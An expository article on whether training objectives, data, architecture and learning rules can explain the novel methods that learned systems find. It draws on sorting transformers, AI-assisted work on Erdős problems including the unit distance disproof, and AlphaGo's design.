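# Whether a learned system's novel method can be explained by its training objective and data

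## What an explanation of a learned method has to explain

Engineers sometimes give a computer system a goal and a set of examples and get back a method that none of them knew. The method may be a procedure for adding numbers, a construction that disproves a mathematical conjecture, or a move in a board game, such as move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. It must have come from what the designers supplied: the goal, the examples, the structure of the system, a rule for correcting errors, and some random numbers. Whether these explain the method depends a good deal on what one wants from an explanation.

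### How training works

Most of the systems that raise this question are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights, and changing them changes what the network computes. Training is an automatic search for weights that work well.

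*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of such a system: architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the fixed structure of the network. It creates an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one solution to another when both fit the data. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of convolutional networks for images, where a feature detector that training forms at one spot also works at every other spot. The data are the training examples, including any that the system generates itself, as when a game program plays against copies of itself. The task takes the form of an objective, a quantity that training pushes up or down, such as an error score or the result of a game. The learning rule determines how errors change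 the network's weights.

A network with a single weight *w* can illustrate a training step. The network multiplies its input by *w*, and the training data contain one example, an input of 2 with a correct output of 6. The objective is to make the squared error, (2*w* − 6)², small. The weight starts at a random value, say 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient, which is the slope of the error as *w* changes, is 2 × (2*w* − 6) × 2 = −16. It is negative, so raising *w* lowers the error. The learning rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, here 0.05, so the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The output is then 3.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 3.

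Real training does the same for all the weights at once. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate each weight's share of the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a step like the one above on a small random batch of examples, while the popular optimizer Adam also rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. The choice of optimizer can affect what the network learns as well as how fast it learns. In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (2026) studied networks that learn to label concepts in images from feedback only on the outcome of reasoning about those concepts. Several labelings can fit such feedback, and networks trained with SGD learned different ones from networks trained with Adam.

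Some systems also search when people use them. Before each move, AlphaGo used trained networks to guide a search through possible continuations of the game, so both the search and the network weights could contribute to a surprising move.

### Specified and discovered procedures

A programmer can sort a list of numbers by writing a program that finds the smallest number, moves it to the output, and repeats until the list is empty. This is a specified procedure, meaning that a person wrote its steps before the program ran. Anyone who wonders why the program looks for the smallest number can ask the programmer.

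In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small transformer to sort. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models, and their attention layers let each position in a sequence draw on information from other positions. Each training example was a list of 16 different whole numbers in random order, followed by the same numbers sorted. The objective measured how well the network predicted the next number in the sorted list, but didn't specify how to find it. A discovered procedure is one that training or search produces without a designer writing down its steps.

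*Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025) used an even looser objective, rewarding a small transformer for eventually producing a sorted list, whether or not it took the shortest path. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, describes the general approach as specifying objectives and then searching "the program space via gradient descent". In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook distinguish the architecture that programmers specify from the structure that emerges in training, whose components take on specialized roles that programmers do not usually anticipate.

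A method that a network discovers is not necessarily new. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, following an earlier analysis by McDougall, describe a one-layer transformer that sorts by attending most strongly to the smallest number larger than the one it has just written and copying that number out. Any programmer would recognize the idea. A network's designers can also influence which method it discovers. Gatmiry and colleagues left out the usual signals that tell a transformer where each item stands in the sequence, because a network that relies on absolute positions cannot handle lists longer than those in its training. That decision ruled out a family of sorting methods before training began.

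### Three meanings of "fully accounted for"

The claim that training fully accounts for a method may mean that the training run caused the method, and that repeating the run with every input and random number fixed would produce it again. It may mean that someone who knew what went into the training could have predicted the method without running the training. Or it may mean that a person can understand why this method arose and not another.

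The claim that a computer program's training caused its method is nearly trivial, because training is a long calculation, and the same calculation on the same numbers gives the same result. Making two runs identical takes work, however. Computers round after almost every operation, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and combine them in an order that varies with the hardware. Fixing the random seed is not enough, because a CPU, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip generate three different sequences from the same seed.

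In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the training data and the stream of random numbers, and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches to the last bit. Replaying the whole run on one machine is still infeasible, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. On a smaller scale, *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports independent runs that ended with identical weights.

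A replay of this kind can prove that nobody added hidden data, but it doesn't make a baffling method any easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that its makers can inspect every weight afterwards, yet nobody feels that they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog. Simon and colleagues write that "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", and they see complexity as the obstacle. So two people can agree completely about what caused a method and still disagree about Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine originates nothing, because they disagree about what anyone could have foreseen or can now understand.

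**Prediction.** Small differences can grow quickly in a calculation that feeds its results back into itself. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) illustrates this with a formula from population biology that computes each new value as 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the previous value. Starting at 0.51 gives a tenth value of about 0.53, while starting at 0.52 gives about 0.996. Neural network training is similarly sensitive. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier twice, changing only one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three.

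By the end the gap had almost closed, at 90.0% against 90.12%. This suggests that a prediction can be right about the totals even when it is wrong about the details. Summers and Dinneen trained a network 100 times, varying only the random starting weights. Final accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, yet any two of the networks disagreed on about 10.7% of the test images.

Different weights might still carry out the same method, so these results alone do not show that methods are unpredictable. Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiment comes closer to showing this. Their two-layer transformer learned one of two algorithms, depending on its random starting weights. Removing the second attention layer does not affect the accuracy of the "single-stage" solution, but the "two-stage" solution fails without it. Both sort lists of the training length with perfect measured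 accuracy, but only the two-stage solution keeps working on longer lists. Of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, 26 learned the two-stage solution, and an observer could not have predicted which 26 from the objective, the data or the architecture.

Knowing the size of the starting weights can restore some predictive power. In the same experiment, when the researchers raised the typical size of the second layer's starting weights from 0.01 to 0.013, all the networks became two-stage. When they raised the first layer's to 0.012 instead, none did. Anyone who knows this can forecast the outcome of a new run, but discovering it took hundreds of training runs. The popular rule of thumb that simpler solutions cope better with unfamiliar inputs would have misled a forecaster here, although it holds for the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, where the single-stage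 networks coped better with longer lists.

In very small cases, we can work out by hand where training will end, without running it. Take the one-weight network above and put a second weight behind the first, so that the output is *w*₂ × *w*₁ × input. Every pair of weights whose product is 3 now fits the example perfectly, and the objective is the same for all of them. With very small steps, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, which keeps *w*₁² − *w*₂² constant throughout training. If *w*₁ starts at 2 and *w*₂ at 1, that difference is 3, and the only positive pair with a product of 3 and the same difference is about 2.20 and 1.36. This is the smallest example of a deep linear network, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a closed formula for such networks predicts which structure they will learn, and in what order.

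No such formula exists for a large language model. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, expect it to predict mainly coarse statistics. Even many of those predictions are not yet possible. For example, error falls along regular curves as models and datasets grow, but nobody can yet calculate how steep those curves are from first principles in realistic settings. For some processes, a shortcut may be impossible. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, formally define a computationally irreducible process and prove that its later states can't be calculated faster than by simulating the process. Deep linear networks show that training is not always irreducible, but whether it is for large networks remains open.

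People who ask why a method arose usually want to know why it arose rather than some alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton: "Every *why* question thus has an implicit *rather than* built into it." *Why this and not that?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that we should explain why one thing happened and not another by contrasting the causes of the first with the absence of corresponding causes of the second.

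In sorting, for example, a network became two-stage rather than single-stage because its second layer started with larger weights. Gatmiry and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger starting weights produce larger early gradients, so the layer that has them develops first. The two-stage network can sort long lists that single-stage networks can't, because longer lists drawn from the same range of numbers have smaller gaps between neighboring values. Small gaps are rare at the training length, so single-stage networks can handle them badly without much penalty in training. They cannot sort a run of consecutive numbers even when the list is short. Differences in the data can also explain differences in method. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained a one-layer sorter on lists with an average gap of about 4.7, its two attention heads divided the range of numbers between them. When the average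 gap was about 2.2, one head ended up counteracting the other's copying.

Researchers can come to understand a model long after they have failed to predict its behavior. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, an image model that labeled an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had given no warning of this mistake. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and anticipate. Stein and Raidl say a person has pragmatic understanding of a set-up when they can foresee its characteristic consequences without exact calculation and can steer it. By that standard, the researchers who learned to choose between the two sorting algorithms understood something about their networks that they could not have learned from a perfect replay.

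Researchers disagree about how far such understanding can reach. Lillicrap and Kording observe that three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, whereas no one has found a compact set of rules for playing Go well. They suspect that much of what a capable network learns is too irregular to compress into anything a person could follow, and they recommend studying how networks learn instead of what they contain after training. This irregularity would seriously limit attempts to explain everything a network does. It would be less of an obstacle to explaining one particular method, which may be compact even when the rest of the network is not.

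### The order of work

To explain a particular method, an investigator first has to check that it is new, since a method already in the training data needs a much shorter explanation. The investigator then lists what the designers specified by hand, because training does not have to explain those parts. The next step is to compare the method with the solutions that score best on the objective. If every best solution uses the method, the objective requires it, and that is most of the explanation. If only some do, as with the two sorting algorithms, the objective permits the method, and something else must explain why the system learned it instead of an alternative. If none does, the objective opposes the method, and there must be a special reason that it survived training.

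The training data, the architecture and the learning rule may each determine what the objective leaves open. Finding out which did often requires examining the network's internals to see which algorithm it runs. Language models usually learn from a large body of text before they go through reinforcement learning, which trains them by reward. An explanation of a language model's method therefore also has to establish whether reinforcement learning created the method or only made an existing one more common.

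## Checking that the method is new, and how new

A method can be new relative to the system's training data, the published record, or what people in the field actually do, and these comparisons often give different answers. The small transformers that learned to sort were trained on sorted lists but no sorting algorithm, so their methods were new relative to that data, though any programmer would recognize at least one of the methods. Conversely, a language model may repeat a proof from an obscure paper in its training data that every living specialist has forgotten. A proof can also consist entirely of published theorems and still take a route that nobody working on the problem had followed.

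The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the individual who has it, even if others have had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody else has had it before. For a trained system, the training data can stand in for what an individual has already met, and the published record can stand in for history. Both substitutes are imperfect, because a system might work out for itself a result that its training data also contain, and people know things that they never publish.

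Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity, which bear on how new an idea is. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as an analogy does. Exploration finds unused possibilities, such as a new chess opening, within an accepted set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Transformation changes the rules to allow ideas that the old rules excluded. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, made when chemists thought of carbon molecules as open chains.

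### A literature check that failed

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered across as many papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. AI companies later adopted the site as an informal test of their models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

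In the autumn of 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was looking for existing solutions to one of the Erdős problems. He told Scientific American that he used to search with Google, but this time he tried ChatGPT, which pointed him to a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. In October Sellke announced that GPT-5, the OpenAI model they had used, had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, relayed the announcement. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

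Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and he had not known about those papers. Weil deleted his post. Sellke's wording had been accurate, because "open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. Bloom had already changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because somebody had rediscovered an old proof.

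The same mistake soon happened again with a proof that a model had written. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved alone. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. In January the pair posted a proof of Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto had used an AI tool called Aristotle to certify that this proof was logically correct, but that check doesn't show whether a proof is new.

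A problem marked as open may already have a solution. A team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model over 700 such problems and reported in January 2026 that it had solved four and found old solutions to nine more, according to Quanta Magazine. More than two thirds of those 13 answers therefore already existed. One old paper is enough to show that a result is not new, but a search that finds none may not have been thorough enough. Such a search is more convincing for a famous problem, since specialists would probably have noticed a solution.

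A result can be new while its method is routine, and most of the early AI solutions to Erdős problems used standard techniques. Problem 1196 was an exception. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no member divides another. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years, starting from Erdős's probabilistic framing. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, and the model took a different route to a proof of less than a page. The proof was new compared with both human practice and the published record.

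### The unit distance problem

A more famous case followed in May 2026. It concerned Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For five points, the maximum is seven. Nobody knows the exact maximum for large *n*, so mathematicians ask how fast it grows.

Placing *n* points in a row, spaced 1 apart, gives *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each point has four neighbors at that distance. Reducing the spacing can give more pairs. An example from Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* uses a spacing of 1/5. Two points are then one unit apart if they differ by 5 steps along a row or column, or by 3 steps one way and 4 the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That gives each point 12 neighbors. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² +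 7². But points near the edge have fewer neighbors, so the smaller spacing gives more pairs only if the grid is large enough. On a 16-by-16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 pairs and a spacing of 1/√65 gives 912.

Erdős's grid gains neighbors slowly as it grows, and factorization explains why. The step "*a* across, *b* up" can be written as the Gaussian integer *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes factor into two mirror-image Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Taking one factor from each of these primes gives the steps of length √65. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*, and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. Including 17, the next prime that factors this way, doubles the number of neighbors from 16 to 32, but it also raises the squared length from 65 to 1,105, which requires a much bigger grid. The usable primes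 keep getting larger, so each doubling requires a larger increase in grid size than the last.

Erdős chose the spacing to obtain about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent falls toward 1 because log log *n* grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best upper bound anyone has proved is *n*^(4/3), from 1984. Refuting the conjecture requires arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero.

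### From one number field to a tower of them

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had done this. The company describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. OpenAI published the proof as *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*. Sellke and Sawhney, who had run the previous autumn's literature search, checked it. Nine outside mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, then wrote a shorter version and added their individual comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

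The construction replaces the Gaussian integers with richer systems of the same kind. Adding a root of some polynomial to the ordinary fractions gives a number field, and the field's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2, since *a* + *bi* takes two. The model's proof starts from a field of some degree *f* that involves only real numbers, then adds *i*. Each member of the enlarged field corresponds to a list of *f* complex numbers, and so to a point in 2*f*-dimensional space.

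The integers of such a field, divided by a fixed whole number, form a grid in that space. The construction keeps only the grid points that lie inside a bounded window, then projects them onto the plane by recording one of their *f* complex coordinates. Some members of the field have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of these to a grid point shifts every coordinate by exactly one unit, so the point's image in the plane moves by one unit and many of the shifted points are still inside the window.

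In a suitable field, an ordinary prime such as 101 breaks into *f* mirror-image pairs of factors. Each pair offers a choice, as 5 and 13 did above, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with *f*. Some combinations don't correspond to an actual number, but that loss is manageable if the field is well chosen. Each point therefore has roughly *a*^*f* neighbors at distance 1, for some constant *a* above 1, while the number of points *n* is roughly *b*^*f* for a larger constant *b*. This means each point has about *n*^δ neighbors, with δ = log *a* / log *b*. This δ does not shrink as *f* grows, which the conjecture ruled out.

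The argument needs an infinite sequence of fields of growing degree in which *a* and *b* stay the same. In particular, the discriminant, which measures how thinly a field's integers are spread, must grow no faster than a constant to the power of the degree. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964 supplies such a sequence. The symmetries of a tower of fields, each containing the one below, form a group described by *d* generators and *r* relations among them. By the refined form of the theorem, a group of this type is infinite if *r* is at most *d*²/4, and the tower then never ends.

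The shorter proof gives a case that readers can check by hand. It starts from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 and allows only these to have repeated factors in the tower of real fields, which limits the growth of the discriminant. The resulting group has 5 generators and at most 5 relations. Requiring 101 to split completely at every level adds one relation, for a total of at most 6. This is less than 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower is infinite.

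The model's proof showed that some δ exists but did not calculate one. The shorter version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened every step and reached 1.014114. With that exponent, the number of points must double about 71 times for the guaranteed number of neighbors per point to double. With the earlier exponent, it must double about 1.6 × 10³⁷ times. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), whose author is not a specialist in the field, mentions a further improvement by Tseng to about 1.0316. Sawin also proved that his version of the argument cannot give an exponent above about 1.243, so reaching the upper limit of 4/3 would require new ideas.

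Alon and colleagues traced parts of the method to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose in 2007. Hendrik Lenstra had built error-correcting codes from infinite towers of fields in 1986, and others soon used them to pack spheres. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had constructed towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the model's method required. Letting the degree grow without limit was new in this setting.

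Sawin explains in his comments why that step was hard to guess. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one richer field and take larger and larger pieces of it, but this gives the same bound as Erdős's for any field. A mathematician who tried this would see no gain from a more complicated field, and so no reason to try a sequence of them. The model's construction instead keeps the window size fixed and changes the field.

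In Boden's terms, the proof is combinational because it joins plane geometry with a distant part of number theory, and exploratory because it extends a known construction. Whether it is also transformational depends on how we define the conceptual space. If the space is "grids built from the integers of some number field", the model found an unexplored part of it. If the space is "grids in a fixed field", where Erdős's successors would naturally have looked, the model broke one of its rules. Boden's categories do not settle which definition is right, so we cannot use them alone to judge how far the proof is from earlier work.

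### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, proposed a more quantitative measure in his comments for Alon and colleagues. He calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gowers's measure is instead the length of the shortest string of bits that would give experts enough hints to rebuild a proof. Anything the experts already know, or can work out as an exercise, adds nothing to that length.

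Hint length alone is not enough, because an expert can replace a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2^*k* strings of that length. Gowers therefore suggests a score of roughly 2^*k* + *t*, where *t* is the time the expert needs to rebuild the proof with the hints. Hints of 10 bits add 1,024 to the score, and hints of 30 bits add more than a billion. Longer hints increase 2^*k* but usually reduce *t*. Gowers sees two remaining flaws, which he thinks can be fixed. The formula leaves out the time spent exploring the tree of possible hints, and it undervalues hints that are short but very surprising.

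Gowers measures the length of a hint by imagining a code book in which common advice has short codes. "Look for a counterexample" might be 0, and "look for a proof" might be 1. His first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample, which would take one bit. But most experts believed the conjecture, and Gowers himself, who had thought about it a little, had never considered trying to disprove it. He concludes that the hint should count for more than one bit. By the standard measure in information theory, a message to which the recipient gave probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. The first hint would be worth 5 bits to an expert who put the chance of a counterexample at 1 in 32.

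The second hint is to generalize the best known construction. Mathematicians give this advice all the time, so its code would be short, and Gowers thinks it would help an expert a lot. An expert who sees Erdős's grid as a set of Gaussian integers would naturally try other number fields. Gowers didn't know enough to go further, so he asked Sawin, who suggested a third hint, which is to try a sequence of fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime factors bounded in size. Sawin expected this to help a great deal, though probably not enough to make the rest routine. For ingredients already in the literature, the expert needs either no hint or a generic hint to look them up. Gowers's impression is that the whole list of hints is fairly short.

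Gowers compares it with a proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz. Erdős had also asked how few different distances *n* points can have among them, and Guth and Katz proved that there must be at least about *n*/log *n*, which is close to what a grid achieves. Their proof brought unexpected tools into the subject, which mathematicians went on to use to solve many other problems. Gowers guesses that its hint list would be quite a bit longer, because several of its ideas had no obvious connection with the question. He says he is "speculating wildly" and gives no count of bits for either proof.

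The comparison mattered to him personally. He had first heard of the result on a video call, misunderstood it as a proof of the conjecture, and spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians were about to become redundant. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he does not claim that this is what happened. A short list of hints would justify his relief. He was still puzzled in August, when *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), a blog post, quoted him asking why the most notable results by language models tend to be examples or counterexamples.

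Understanding AI reports two results that come close to testing the measure. Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, a weaker, publicly available model, also disproved the conjecture when given a small hint. OpenAI's internal model succeeded without hints in about half of its attempts at the largest computing budget. Both results are consistent with a proof that needs only a short list of hints. But Ma chose the hint after the answer was public, and the 2^*k* term is supposed to measure mostly the difficulty of knowing which hint to give.

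### Judging a proof after seeing it

Gowers wrote his hints with the proof in front of him, and everyone else who assessed its novelty had also seen it. This weakens all of their assessments, because once a proof is known to work, each step looks like one that a competent person would have taken.

Bloom had expected AI to make some progress on problems of this kind eventually, but he was still very surprised by the news. His surprise faded a little when he heard that the result was a counterexample, and a little more when he saw that it generalized Erdős's construction. He explains the 80-year wait by four conditions that rarely occur together. A good mathematician would have to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be worth the effort, and know enough about field towers to see that the theory could complete the argument. On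 this account, no single step was beyond people, but the model, unusually, met all four conditions at once.

Melanie Matchett Wood goes further and says she believes that if experts like the nine who commented had set out to find a counterexample a month earlier, and spent as much time on it as they spent studying the model's proof, they would have found one. But she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. This is a large concession, because part of what the model's proof contributed was a reason to look.

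Arul Shankar describes the proof as very "human" but extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". He points out that number theorists in some areas often fix a prime and vary the field, so this part of the method has precedents. He adds that using a tower of fields is much less common.

Jacob Tsimerman has the most useful evidence because he had tried the problem before the model solved it. At a colleague's suggestion, he had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number fields of bounded degree. He also considered letting the degree increase, but he found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, and he made no progress. In Gowers's terms, Tsimerman already had the first two hints and a good part of the third. He still did not find the proof, which suggests that *t* was large even for an expert with a good list.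 He names some of the remaining choices, such as how big to make the primes and the window, and how many primes to force apart when each one makes the fields harder to construct. He warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious after seeing it finished.

Opinions recorded before the result appeared help guard against this temptation. On April 16, 2026, five weeks before the announcement, Bloom listed the problem among his top ten Erdős problems to show that not all Erdős problems are easy. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Noga Alon, who often heard Erdős lecture on the problem, thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. These facts make it hard to argue that the answer was easy to find, but they are compatible with Bloom's view that most people who tried were mistakenly looking for a proof instead of a disproof.

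Another check on hindsight is what others can do with a method afterwards. Bloom asks whether any such proof has taught mathematicians something about the problem. Here he gives "a moderated yes", because the proof revealed that deep number theory is more relevant to plane geometry than anyone suspected, but supplied no powerful new geometric tools. Quanta Magazine reports that he and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version, for real numbers, of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". He also expected AI to solve many problems soon that would be hard to explain away as easier than they had looked.

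### What the record of the model's reasoning shows

Reasoning models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI published a version of this text for the unit distance proof, and readers can use it to examine the search without relying on anyone's hindsight.

In OpenAI's record, the model checks whether a modern theorem about points and circles might already prove Erdős right. The available methods give exponents like 4/3 or 3/2, which are too weak, so it turns to arrangements outside the usual grid, beginning with high-dimensional ones. Alon and colleagues quote a later passage where the model writes that extreme examples may need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, that this might be a source of counterexamples, and that "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar studied the text and found that a significant majority of it is an attempt to build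 a counterexample. The model ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics until it reached the crucial one, which it then worked out methodically.

So Gowers's first hint, though very valuable to human experts, may have been of little value to the model. Shankar's explanation is a mixture of good intuition, a willingness to try ideas that are unlikely to work and a tendency to attempt constructions. Bloom and Gowers put more weight on patience and breadth of knowledge. We can't decide between these explanations from the record, because it shows that the model tried to disprove the conjecture but not what in its training inclined it to do so.

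The record also has gaps. OpenAI calls it "abridged", so a reader cannot count the abandoned ideas or be sure that it keeps the emphasis of the full text. Gowers saw no sign in it that the model searches for hints less efficiently than people do, but he concedes that much of the real work may happen behind each written step. The record covers a successful attempt, but about half of the attempts failed even at the largest budget. OpenAI found the proof while running the model on a collection of Erdős problems and did not say in the announcement how many others it tried. Wood warns that readers who never see models' false proofs can easily draw wrong conclusions from the correct one.

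The finished paper is little help in tracing the ideas. People used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve its exposition, and Wood notes that the paper does not properly cite closely related earlier work. When a human author leaves out such references, colleagues assume that the author came up with the ideas independently, but they cannot assume this of a model that is in some sense familiar with the whole literature. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought likely indicates that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which texts the model trained on, so outsiders cannot confirm that they included this work.

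## Listing what the designers wrote in

A method can be new to everyone and still rest largely on knowledge that people built into the system by hand. For a game-playing program, a list of that knowledge covers the rules, how positions are represented in the input, any symmetries the designers exploited, the search procedure, the scoring of finished games and the examples that training started from. The system may have discovered anything not on the list, though some of it will turn out to be copied from human examples.

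### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015.

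The designers wrote the rules into the program and chose what its neural networks would receive as input. The input was a stack of 48 grids, most of which recorded facts that follow directly from the rules, such as the color of each stone or the number of empty points next to its group. Three grids contained more guidance on how to play. Two of them showed whether a move would succeed in a ladder, a chase in which one player keeps threatening capture and the other keeps escaping, sometimes across the whole board. The third marked moves as sensible if they were legal and didn't fill in the player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive.

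A policy network first learned from 29.4 million positions, taken from 160,000 games between strong human players, to estimate how likely a human was to play each move. Its first choice matched the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen in training, compared with 55.7% when the input was only the raw board and the move history. The other grids therefore added little accuracy, although small gains in accuracy made a large difference to playing strength.

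A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day, it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Silver and colleagues used the improved copy to generate games for a value network, which estimates the winner from a single position. They also built a fast, crude move-picker from small stone patterns and some handcrafted rules. The program used it for rollouts, which are quick games played to the end to see who wins. Since rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important, they trained the policy network on all eight orientations of each position.

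People also wrote every step of the search that combined these parts, and this search accounts for much of AlphaGo's strength. The policy network alone scored 1,517 and the full program scored 2,890, on a rating scale where a 230-point gap means the stronger player wins 79% of games.

This leaves the judgment stored in the networks' weights about which moves deserve attention and who is ahead. Some of this judgment is imitation. Baker and Fan (2017) note in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that the program learned from human games and usually follows the standard corner sequences, called joseki, but departs from them in a few places. When it invades a corner early, it omits some exchanges that textbooks include. In a complicated family of sequences called the Magic Sword, it often accepts being shut in to gain territory. These departures are better candidates for discovery than the many sequences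 that match human practice.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The list is much shorter for the next system, AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games, the handcrafted input grids, the rollouts and the ban on filling one's own eyes. A single network started from random weights and learned only from games the program played against itself.

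"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" lists four pieces of Go knowledge that remained in the program. The program had the complete rules, including a limit of 722 moves per game. It had an explicit scoring rule that works even when the players stop before settling their borders. The network's input had the shape of the board. The designers still used rotations and reflections, and always presented the board from the point of view of the player to move.

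This list covers only what the designers would have to replace for a different game. A full inventory also includes the tree search, a network architecture borrowed from image recognition, search settings tuned by an automatic optimizer, and deliberate noise. In self-play, a quarter of each move's starting probability came from random numbers, so that the search might try any move. On an empty board, this noise contributed an average of about 0.0007 per move, seven times the probability that AlphaGo's policy network gave to move 37.

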